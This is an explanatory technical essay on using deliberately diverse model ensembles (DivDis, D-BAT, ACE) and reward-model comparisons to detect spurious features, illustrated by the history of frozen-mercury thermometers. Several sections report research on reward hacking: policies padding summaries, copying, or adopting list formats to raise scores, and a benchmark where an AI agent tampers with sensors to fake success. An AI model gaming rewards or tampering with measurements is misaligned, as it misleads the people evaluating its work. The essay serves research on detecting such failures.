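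Training alone does not show which head uses the feature the developer wanted, so DivDis adds a labelling step. It ranks the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, a person labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. If one head classifies by the bird and the other by the background, one labelled photo of a duck on a lawn is enough to choose between them. The researchers normally used 16 labels. They also describe choosing without new labels, by examining heat maps that show which part of a training image each head responds to.

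On Waterbirds-CC, the chosen head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. When the researchers applied the same labelling step to an ordinary ensemble, the chosen model reached only 36.0%, because labels can't select a bird classifier from an ensemble that doesn't contain one. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 labels.

### D-BAT: disagreement on every new input

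Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains separate models in sequence. The first, h₁, is an ordinary model. The developer then freezes it and trains a second, h₂, to minimise

L(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂), where A = −log[p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)]

L(h₂) is the error on the labelled data, and the method averages A over the target data. Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ assigns to answer 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is therefore the probability that the two models answer differently. The loss is lowest when they disagree on every target input.

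D-BAT looks for the model that fits the training data but disagrees most with h₁ on the new inputs, because that disagreement limits how wrong h₁ can be in the worst case. If some model that fits the training data is also right about the new inputs, h₁'s error on them cannot exceed this largest disagreement.

On the coloured digits, the better of the two models reached 90.2% accuracy. In another test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit and vehicle always matched in training. Accuracy on the vehicles was 50.0% with ordinary training and 73.3% with D-BAT. When the target data showed animals such as frogs and cats instead of vehicles, D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0%. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on photographs of household and office objects it made almost no difference.

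Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen target data can introduce a new shortcut. If the new inputs are easy to tell from the old ones, h₂ can use the same feature as h₁ and reverse the prediction whenever an input looks new. The models then disagree as the loss requires, but h₂ has learned nothing else about the task.

### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

DivDis and D-BAT each build in an assumption about how often the right pair of concepts should disagree. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define the mix rate as the true share of new inputs on which the candidate concepts give different answers. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), takes a lower bound on this rate from the user.

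With two heads, N target inputs and an assumed lower bound r̄, ACE first calculates for every input the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1. It takes the k = N·r̄/2 inputs with the highest probability and trains the heads towards exactly those answers. It does the same for the opposite pair of answers. The loss on the target data is

(1/k) Σ [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

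where ℓ is the usual penalty for giving a label low probability, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two heads' parameters, and each sum covers its own k inputs. All other target inputs drop out of the loss. ACE makes a new selection at every batch, and the bound rises gradually from zero to r̄, so small accidental differences between the heads grow into confident ones.

Training each head to give definite answers also moves its decision boundary into gaps between clusters of inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in such gaps too, but the loss cannot be used to test that assumption.

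### One hundred new pictures

Suppose a developer has 100 new bird pictures, 50 of waterbirds and 50 of landbirds. Five of the waterbirds are on land and five of the landbirds are on water, so classifying by bird and classifying by background give different answers on 10 pictures. For each method, the table shows the number of disagreements that minimizes its loss on the new pictures, and how many of those disagreements must fall on pictures where bird and background match.

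| Method | Disagreements at lowest loss | Disagreements with no basis in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 50 | At least 40 |
| D-BAT | 100 | 90 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 10 or more | None required |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 50 or more | At least 40 |

The two DivDis heads differ on 50 of the 100 pictures because two independent answers, each positive half the time, differ half the time. A correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of 0.37, about midway between 0 for independent heads and 0.69 for identical ones, so DivDis penalises the correct pair. D-BAT penalises it more heavily. If both correct heads are 99% confident, each of the 90 pictures on which they agree adds 3.9 to the loss, compared with 0.02 for each picture on which they differ.

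With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects five pictures in each direction, exactly the ones on which the concepts differ, so correct heads incur almost no penalty. With a bound of 0.5, it selects 25 in each direction. Bird and background must match in 20 of each 25, and ACE penalizes correct heads for agreeing on those pictures. A bound below 0.1 would avoid this conflict but push the heads apart less, and a bound of zero would make ACE the same as ordinary training.

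The losses push the heads towards these targets, but training may stop short of them because the heads must also fit the labelled pictures and the developer can reduce the weight on disagreement. The target for DivDis depends on how common each label is. If each concept applied to only 20 of the 100 pictures, independence would mean 32 disagreements. Daniels and colleagues prove the general result for two concepts. The true pair minimises DivDis's loss only when the mix rate is the one that independence implies, D-BAT's loss only when the mix rate is 1, and ACE's loss whenever the bound for each direction is no higher than the true rate.

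### Tests across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations, including joined images, birds, faces and pairs of sentences. They set the mix rate in the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 and measured how well the two heads matched the two concepts. The results matched the theory. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and became less accurate as the rate rose. DivDis reached its highest accuracy at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat all the others at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates, where its assumption was false.

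The researchers used test labels to match each head to a concept, so these scores show whether the concepts were present in the ensemble but don't measure how hard it is to choose between them.

They also ran the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds data, which include some exceptions to the correlation. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
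|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

DivDis and ACE with the higher bound are too close to separate on worst-group accuracy. They differ clearly in the background column, where ACE's second head learned the rival concept much more cleanly. That column matters as much as the first to someone who wants to know what other concepts fit the data.

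D-BAT's poor result may be partly due to the weight Daniels and colleagues gave its disagreement term. They used 0.15 on the bird data, and they note that the original experiments found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. D-BAT's developers had reported 88.7% on Waterbirds.

The ACE paper states two limitations. First, results depend on the lower bound. The researchers suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that does not greatly increase the loss on held-out data, but they knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off for that increase. Second, whatever the lower bound, heads can learn to disagree based on features unrelated to the task, as long as they still fit the labelled data.

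Another experiment, on measurement tampering detection, is closer to reward models. A model sees sensors that report a good outcome and must tell real successes from cases where an AI agent interfered with the sensors. In the trusted examples, the outcome is good whenever the sensors report a good one, so the two concepts coincide. ACE learned to separate them on two small language-model benchmarks, with about 10% faked successes in the untrusted data, and outperformed DivDis on both. A specialised method that looks for disagreement between sensors did best, although ACE came within a percentage point of it on one benchmark.

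### Why different answers are not enough

Two years before the ACE paper, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found that the performance of DivDis and D-BAT depends heavily on the unlabelled target data (*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, 2023). They varied how often digit and vehicle matched in the unlabelled images. D-BAT did best when the two always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they were unrelated. Under other conditions, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points from its best. Adjusting the weight on disagreement or adding more models didn't make up the loss.

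They also proved that a large set of very different models can be useless. Suppose there are four new inputs and the right answer to each is 0. Seven models could answer

0101, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1001 and 1111.

Any two of the rival models agree on at most two inputs, yet none gets more than two right. The proof extends this to larger sets of inputs, where there are nearly twice as many models as inputs and each model does no better than guessing. A flexible network can produce any of these patterns while fitting the training data, so training needs something besides the disagreement loss to favour sensible rivals.

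In practice, how well the rival models do on new inputs depends on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered scores on standard image tests by up to 20 points. Training more rivals didn't make up the loss. D-BAT's best model on Waterbirds-CC scored 57.1% whether they trained two models or five. The best architecture also depended on the target data. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet18, a common image network. With another set, it scored 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the ResNet18.

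Large datasets pose a separate difficulty. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted how many different answers five models gave to each slightly corrupted image. Ordinary models with different seeds gave 1.09 on average, and models trained with either D-BAT's or DivDis's loss gave 1.04, so these losses, which reward disagreement, produced no extra diversity. The researchers retrained only the last two layers of each network, which may have left too little room to learn a new feature.

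Their own method, which encourages disagreement on hard training images, had the opposite problem in one configuration. The five models each gave a different answer to practically every image, including ordinary ones, where at most one answer could be right. The number of different answers therefore no longer distinguished corrupted images from ordinary ones, although a finer measure based on the models' probabilities still did.

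### How far a rival could differ

A developer might not need a rival that is fit to use. It may be enough to know how far a model that fits the data could differ from the one in hand. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) defines the disagreement discrepancy between a model h and a rival f as

Δ(h, f) = P_new[f ≠ h] − P_old[f ≠ h]

which is the share of new inputs on which they disagree minus the share of familiar inputs on which they do. The method trains f, called the critic, to make this as large as possible.

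The result limits h's error on new inputs, assuming that, from familiar inputs to new ones, h's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the best critic does. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones. The rise in disagreement, called the discrepancy, is 27 points, so under the assumption h is wrong on at most 32% of new inputs, plus an allowance for finite samples. Nobody can confirm the assumption without labels for the new inputs.

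The bound also depends on finding a strong critic, since a weak one makes the model look safer than it is. Training can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so researchers use a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two earlier losses can miss the largest disagreement when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. Those losses favour particular values for the classes other than h's answer. The replacement, −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for h's answer, only pushes p down. Across 130 combinations of model and shifted image data, training with it found the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time.

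With two classes, the old and new losses are equivalent, so the flaw should not affect reward models trained on comparisons between two responses. Another weakness would still affect them. The critic in these experiments was a single linear layer on top of h's own frozen network, so it could not use a feature that h had discarded. Marchant and colleagues also found that, with either loss, the error bounds failed more often than they should have at strict confidence levels. A trained critic's discrepancy is best read as a lower bound on the largest possible difference between h and a rival.

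### Applying the methods to reward models

No known work from 2025 or 2026 uses DivDis, D-BAT or ACE to train rival reward models. The technique is still used for images, as in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which trains heads to fit clean satellite or aerial pictures and disagree on blurred ones.

Research on reward models mostly uses disagreement that comes from different seeds or data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures the standard deviation of scores from reward models with different seeds or data splits, and treats a large value as a sign that a response is off-distribution. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) surveys several uses of such disagreement, including penalizing uncertain scores, choosing comparisons for people to label, and training a generator to find responses on which two reward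 models disagree. In the last case, the developer searches for new inputs on which existing models differ, whereas DivDis and related methods keep the inputs fixed and change the models.

Two other projects resemble parts of this approach. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models so that the share of models that prefer a response matches the share of annotators who preferred it. Their disagreement therefore reflects differences between annotators, not doubt about unfamiliar responses. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses a few labelled examples from a new user to give more weight to the heads that fit that user best, which is similar to DivDis's labelling step.

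The losses themselves would transfer easily to reward models, because a Bradley–Terry model is already a two-class classifier. It outputs 1 if it prefers the first response of a pair and 0 if it prefers the second. If a developer enters every pair in both orders, exactly half the labels are 1, and each disagreement in one direction has a counterpart in the other. An ACE user would then need to guess only one rate of disagreement. DivDis would push two reward models towards disagreeing on half of all pairs.

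The data are harder to adapt because the image experiments mostly assume that several features fit the labels perfectly, and no feature fits human preferences that well. If annotators chose the longer summary in 70% of pairs, a model that only compared lengths would be almost as accurate as Eisenstein and colleagues' best summary models. Whether it counts as fitting the data equally well depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up.

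The unlabelled pairs would come from the current policy, which raises D-BAT's shortcut problem. A policy's writing often has a recognisable style, so a rival reward model might learn to detect that style and reverse its own preferences only when it appears. One precaution would be to include responses from several policies and from the people or models that wrote the original training responses. The mix rate would also change during policy training, since a policy that starts padding its responses will produce more pairs in which length and quality conflict.

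### Disagreement that somebody made

Nobody designed mercury, alcohol and water to differ, so the gaps between their readings came from the liquids themselves. DivDis trains its heads to disagree on new inputs. If two heads disagree on half of them, that figure depends on the training loss as well as the data, and the developer could have obtained a different one by changing λ₁.

The rate at which networks disagree can indicate how often they are wrong, but only if they weren't trained to disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compared networks trained on the same images with different seeds. If two networks are each wrong on a share ε of new images, they could disagree on anywhere from none to 2ε of them. In the experiments, the disagreement rate was close to ε, so it gave an estimate of the error without labels. This also held for many kinds of unfamiliar images,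 but not all.

A dishonest instrument maker could do something similar by marking 0 and 100 correctly on a thermometer and spacing the degrees between them so that it disagrees with a mercury thermometer. The altered thermometer would pass calibration, but the disagreement would not be evidence about temperature. Benoit and colleagues' seven models are like the altered thermometer. Real liquids offer some protection against this because nobody can choose how alcohol expands, whereas a large network can give almost any output between its training examples.

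A rival model trained to disagree shows that the training data and architecture allow another answer, which a seed ensemble may miss. If a thorough search finds no such rival, because strong pressure to disagree on certain pairs always lowers accuracy on familiar comparisons, the data probably constrain the answer on those pairs. A limited search is weaker evidence, since models can agree for other reasons. The ImageNet models, for example, may have stayed alike only because most of their layers could not change.

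The developer can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data by varying how strongly the loss pushes the models to disagree. In ACE, the developer raises the lower bound in steps and tracks the loss on held-out inputs. If the loss stays low up to a bound of 0.1 and then climbs, there are probably no more inputs on which the heads can differ cleanly. Disagreement discrepancy has a built-in control, since it subtracts the critic's disagreement on familiar inputs. Neither check rules out a rival built on an irrelevant feature, so a person should read the pairs on which the models differ most and try to identify what each model rewards. If one rewards length and the other accuracy, they are like thermometers filled with different liquids, and the developer still has to work out which one is wrong.

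## Finding which instrument has failed, and noticing when all have

In January 1735 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin read −120 °F (−84 °C) from a mercury thermometer at Yeniseisk in Siberia, lower than anyone had recorded outdoors. He trusted the thermometer because it was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". Charles Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783) explained that the mercury had started to freeze. Mercury shrinks sharply when it solidifies, so its level had dropped far below the mark for the real temperature, which Blagden thought was only a few degrees below mercury's freezing point of −39 °F.

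When the mercury in a thermometer freezes, the reading doesn't reveal the failure, and other mercury thermometers fail in the same way. One afternoon in January 1760, Andrew Hellant, an official in Lapland, found that the mercury in a thermometer marked down to −58 °F had sunk into the bulb. He assumed the instrument was broken until he looked at the others hanging nearby and concluded that the cold was real, but the mercury had frozen in all of them.

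Gmelin even used his thermometer to dismiss the evidence against it. In the winter of 1736–37, a colleague at Yakutsk wrote to him that the mercury in a barometer had frozen. Gmelin went to look, saw the mercury broken into short solid-looking pieces, and decided that moisture left over from cleaning had frozen instead. He had the mercury dried, and it stayed liquid even though his thermometer showed a lower temperature than before. But Blagden points out that the thermometer could not measure temperatures below mercury's freezing point, so it couldn't show that the second test was colder than the first.

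The way the readings changed gave clues. At Kirenga Fort the following winter, Gmelin's thermometer stood at −46 °F for two days, dropped to −108 °F, and then climbed to −19 °F within half an hour. Blagden attributed this to mercury that had frozen and stuck in the tube. When the weather turned milder, the thread in the tube melted first and slid down into the space left by the shrunken mercury in the bulb, so the warming air made the reading plunge. Hellant saw the same thing when he held a thermometer in front of a fire, but still did not doubt that it measured the temperature of the air.

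### From frozen mercury to a freezing point

Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, discovered the fault by accident in December 1759. He was mixing nitric acid with snow to see how cold he could make the mixture, and his thermometer fell to −100 °F, then −244 °F, then −352 °F. He took the thermometer out to see whether the bulb had cracked. The bulb was whole, but the mercury did not move for more than 12 minutes. Eleven days later he repeated the experiment, broke the bulb and found a lump of shiny metal that he could flatten with a pestle.

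Someone can know that an instrument has failed without knowing what the correct reading was. Even after Braun learned that the mercury had frozen, he still believed that his mixtures had reached hundreds of degrees below zero. He didn't separate the shrinkage caused by cooling from the shrinkage caused by freezing.

Henry Cavendish designed an apparatus that did reveal it, and Thomas Hutchins, governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, used it in experiments for the Royal Society. Black and Hutchins's *Experiments for ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* describes the experiments, and Cavendish explains the reasoning in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold*. Hutchins placed the bulb of a small mercury thermometer inside a larger glass ball, also full of mercury, and lowered the ball into a freezing mixture. Freezing gives off heat, so a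 partly frozen liquid stays at its freezing point until nearly all of it is solid. While the outer mercury was partly frozen, it held the inner thermometer at mercury's freezing point, which Hutchins wanted to measure, and kept the colder mixture from cooling it further.

He put another mercury thermometer directly into the freezing mixture. In the first experiment the protected thermometer stayed at −40 °F for about half an hour, while the unprotected one fell to −448 °F. Alcohol thermometers showed that the mixture was only two or three degrees colder than freezing mercury. Nearly all of the roughly 400-degree difference between the two mercury thermometers came from one of them freezing.

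Ordinary calibration errors were much smaller. When the instruments came back to London, Cavendish and his colleagues tested them in boiling water and ice. One of the protected thermometers read 215.3 °F in boiling water instead of 212, so its reading of −40 corresponded to a true temperature of about −38.7. Two unprotected ones read roughly four and six degrees too low near the freezing point of mercury. Cavendish could correct these errors afterwards, but no correction would have recovered a temperature from the reading of −448.

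The design had a weakness, because mercury can stay liquid a few degrees below its freezing point. In the fourth to seventh experiments the outer mercury did this, and the inner thermometer froze first. Matthew Guthrie, a physician in St Petersburg, ran into the same problem. He stirred liquid mercury with a mercury thermometer, watched the thermometer fall off the bottom of its scale at −305 °F, and wrongly concluded that pure mercury must freeze at some still lower temperature. Blagden's remedy was to fill the thermometer with a different substance from the one being frozen.

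### Thermometers of other kinds

Alcohol was the obvious choice, although it made a worse thermometer than mercury in most respects. An inaccurate instrument can expose the failure of a better one if the two fail under different conditions, and alcohol stays liquid far below mercury's freezing point. Two alcohol thermometers at Hudson's Bay read −29 °F and −30 °F where the mercury ones read −40 °F, so alcohol's error was about ten degrees rather than hundreds. At Hampstead in February 1783, Cavendish put a mercury thermometer into a freezing mixture, watched its reading fall to −110 °F, and replaced it with an alcohol one, which read −30 °F. After correcting for the warmer alcohol in the stem, he calculated that the mixture was about five degrees colder than freezing mercury.

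Hutchins had found what a mercury thermometer reads in freezing mercury, but that reading is the right temperature only if mercury contracts evenly all the way down. According to NYU's lecture notes, Claude Pouillet dealt with this in 1837 by using a thermocouple, a junction of two metals (here bismuth and copper) that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. He checked it against an air thermometer in a paste containing dry ice, then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Chang calls the result a consistent ring of measurement methods, because the expansion of air, the current and the expansion of alcohol all seemed to change in proportion to one another.

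This agreement is stronger evidence than that of Hellant's thermometers, because freezing mercury could not have affected air, alcohol and a metal junction in the same way. It still didn't prove the readings accurate. Veltcheva and colleagues give the present value for mercury's triple point, which is practically the same as its freezing point, as 234.3156 K, or −38.83 °C. Pouillet's methods agreed to within half a degree but were about 1.7 degrees too low. They were also not fully independent, because he had checked the thermocouple against the air thermometer, so an error in one could have passed to the other. His ring ruled out an error of hundreds of degrees, but could not rule out an error of a degree or two.

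### Checking that the instruments face the same object

When two reward models disagree, a developer should check that both received the same input before trying to find out which one is wrong. Different inputs may cause the disagreement even if both models work correctly.

The 12 mK discrepancy in Veltcheva and colleagues' cryostat, an insulated vessel cooled by liquid nitrogen, is a good example. Their Polish laboratory first compared its thermometers in a stirred alcohol bath down to −75 °C, where they mostly agreed to within 0.3 mK. For lower temperatures the laboratory moved them to the cryostat, and large differences appeared at −88 °C and below. The researchers attributed these to uneven temperatures in the cryostat. The abrupt change on moving to a new vessel supports that explanation, since there is no other reason to think the platinum in the thermometers changed its behaviour in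 the same interval.

The differences were also fairly repeatable. Readings taken on the way down and on the way up generally agreed to within a few millikelvin, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, a reward model normally gives the same badly formatted text the same score twice.

Two reward models can receive different inputs in many ways. Each family of language models uses its own markers to show where the user's message ends and the response begins, and a developer can easily apply one family's markers to another's model. One model may also cut off long responses earlier than another. Many reward models compute the score from the network's internal state at the last piece of text, so if a response loses its final paragraph, the score comes from a different ending. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) takes its measurements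 at this last position.

A developer can check the inputs directly by saving exactly what each model received, after formatting and truncation, and comparing them. The developer can also rescore short, plain responses that fit within every model's limit. If the models agree on those but diverge suddenly at one model's length limit, the input is probably at fault, as it was in the cryostat. If they diverge gradually as responses get longer, that suggests the fault is in the models themselves.

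Even the order of the options can matter. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between positions A and D, and the performance of all five reward models they tested varied with its position, by 2% to 28%. When Eisenstein and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of responses, they presented each pair in both orders, took eight answers per order and used the majority.

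### Looking for a cause inside the reward model

Braun found the cause of the strange readings by looking at the mercury. Nobody can see what a reward model responds to, but a developer can change one feature of a response without affecting its correctness and check whether the score changes.

Fein and colleagues did this for several suspected biases. Their five reward models were the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, three others near the top, and an older model based on the DeBERTa network. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect one, and a padded version of the correct one, averaging about 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

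None of the five models passed. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but preferred the padded correct answers by a wide margin. Several newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this sometimes overcorrected.

In another test, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also tested whether the models score answers higher for agreeing with the user, using only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion.

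| Feature changed | What the five models did | Would comparing them reveal the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Some rewarded padding, others penalised it | Yes, on long responses |
| Hedging | All preferred a direct wrong answer | Hardly, since all lean the same way |
| User suggests a wrong answer | Chose it 24% to 63% of the time | Only where some resist and others do not |

The last column is an inference from the results, and it shows why a developer should run these tests even on models that agree. Length bias creates disagreement because it differs between models, but five models that all penalize hedging will strongly favor the same wrong answer.

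The test with wrong suggestions also gives some idea of where a bias comes from. Three of the models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork, but were built on different language models. They went along with the user's mistake 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. A model from the Allen Institute for AI, built on a Llama network the same size as that of the 31% Skywork model, did so 58% of the time. The underlying network and the training both seem to affect the bias, much as the glass and the mercury both affected Regnault's readings.

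Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response's style was of a particular language model, compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. So a reward model can give a response too much or too little credit because its style resembles a particular language model's.

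A reward model's known bias may not have decided a particular case. A model that favours length, for example, may still be right that the longer of two responses is better. To check, the developer can shorten the longer response without removing any content and rescore it with both models. If only one model changes its preference, length probably explains the disagreement.

Fein and colleagues also have a way to intervene inside the network, which is as close as anyone comes to breaking the bulb. They collect the network's internal states for texts with a feature and for matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p, and they remove that direction from the state h before computing the score:

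h′ = h − (p · h) p

For the DeBERTa model, removing the length direction reduced the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A developer could remove the length direction from two models that disagree and see whether their scores move closer together, though the paper does not test this. The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because the researchers could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

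### Asking a judge built on other data

If the inputs match and no known bias explains the disagreement, a developer can bring in a different kind of judge. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show why that judge's training data matter more than its accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges to evaluate policies trained against their reward models. One was a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. It matched human choices between summaries 79.5% of the time, more often than any of the smaller models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better response. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. As reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point, their win rates under PaLM 2 fell in some cases where T5-XXL's evaluation was more favorable.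 Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

T5-XXL was like a better-made mercury thermometer, more accurate in its normal range but likely to fail where the others did. PaLM 2 was like an alcohol thermometer, which fails at different temperatures. This is a reason to keep some judges with different training data, even if they score lower on familiar comparisons.

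PaLM 2 was not an independent judge, however. The policy in the dialogue task was a small version of PaLM 2, and Fein and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may react to a familiar writing style, although they tested reward models, not prompted judges. This is less of a concern for the summarisation results, because the policy there was a T5 model. Even so, any two language models have probably learned from overlapping web text. A human reader is a better check when the response is short enough to read, though people have their own biases, including some that reward models learned from them.

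### Faults that every member rewards

The steps so far begin with a disagreement, but Hellant's thermometers all agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the same problem in reward models. They trained policies against an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds, and separately against each member. They then read the outputs and found five ways the policies had drifted from both their starting behaviour and the preference data.

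The clearest case was in the dialogue task. About 8% of responses in the preference data used a certain list format, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected responses, so the format on its own did not distinguish good responses from bad ones. Most of the reward models still led their policies to use it. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for the policy trained on the ensemble's average score and for three of the policies trained on single members.

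Only three of the five policies reached that level, so the members did differ somewhat. The other two members did not necessarily give lists low scores, since a policy can find another way to a high score before it finds lists. Averaging the members' scores was not enough to stop the lists.

The summarisation policies exploited other faults in the reward models. Summaries became twice as long under the ensemble, although the summaries people preferred in the preference data were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The longest stretch of text shared by a summary and its source also doubled, because the policy was copying more. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate set of policies for factual consistency, the outputs quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because saying less leaves less room for error. All the ensemble's members showed this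 effect. Ensembles also gave only small improvements on this task, and using different pretraining seeds for the members made little difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a fair measure of uncertainty near the boundary between responses people prefer and those they reject, because small differences in training put the models on different sides. A policy in training can move far from that boundary, into a region where the data contain nothing to correct the models. If the models all learned that slightly longer summaries are better, they may all extend that trend to summaries twice as long. The researchers suggest that other methods may fail for the same reason, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. They recommend methods that account for how far a response lies from the preference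 data.

The mercury thermometers failed together for a different reason: mercury freezes at −39 °F. Once Cavendish had established this, people knew the temperature below which the thermometers were unreliable. Reward models have no known comparable limit, and a policy that moves away from the training data may reach a fault much sooner in one direction than in another.

### Changes that no member registers

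*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) shows that disagreement can even fall as errors grow. The study tested world models, which predict what will happen when a robot acts, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A frozen, pretrained vision network turned each image into a list of numbers, and three separately trained predictors used that list to predict the list for the next image. The researchers converted the predictions into block positions and compared them with the true positions in the simulator.

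When the floor became slippery halfway through a run, the error in the predicted position rose to 2.79 times that of an otherwise identical run on the normal floor, but disagreement between the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

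Khan and Šiljak then looked for the reason. Each predictor received three frames of history, from which it could have inferred the block's motion. When they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all signs of motion, the error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. A separate classifier could often identify slippery-floor runs from the same frozen features, so at least some of the information was available, but the predictors had not learned to use it. In training, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, and the current image and action were almost enough to predict the next image.

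Preference data could have the same effect on reward models. If answers that sound careful are nearly always accurate in the training comparisons, every member of an ensemble may give a high score to a false answer that sounds careful, so their scores would not diverge.

Khan and Šiljak expect that a more diverse ensemble would not solve their problem, because varying the starting weights does not make a predictor use information it ignores. They have not yet tested ensembles with different vision networks. Methods such as DivDis and ACE might do better, but only if the unlabelled data include cases where the features conflict. The study was also limited to one simulated task and three predictors, which had about 5% of the original model's training steps. On familiar data, disagreement did rank one-step errors reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth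 step when the model had to build on its own predictions.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among reward models is evidence only to the extent that they would have made different mistakes. The table shows how quickly its value falls as their mistakes overlap, using five models that each choose the wrong response in 20% of pairs. In the middle row, a shared flaw misleads all five on 10% of pairs, and each model errs independently on one in nine of the rest, which keeps its total error rate at 20%.

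| Source of the errors | Pairs on which all five agree | Share of those pairs they get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 0.1% |
| Half from a common flaw | 60% | 17% |
| All from a common flaw | 100% | 20% |

If the models' errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is almost always right. If half of each model's errors come from a common flaw, a unanimous verdict is only slightly more reliable than one model's, and adding many more models makes it less reliable. Twenty such models all agree on about 19% of pairs and are wrong on 54% of those, because they rarely all get an ordinary pair right but always fail together on the 10% of pairs that trigger the flaw. Training a policy to raise the models' scores will push it toward outputs that trigger the flaw, so that share will rise.

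A developer can use comparisons that people have already judged to estimate how independent the models' errors are. If two models are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of pairs. A much higher figure suggests a common flaw, although some of the excess may come from careless human labels, which make every good model look wrong on the same pairs. The estimate applies only to responses like those people have judged. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies produced lists and long summaries at rates far from those in the preference data, so a test on those data might well have missed the problem.

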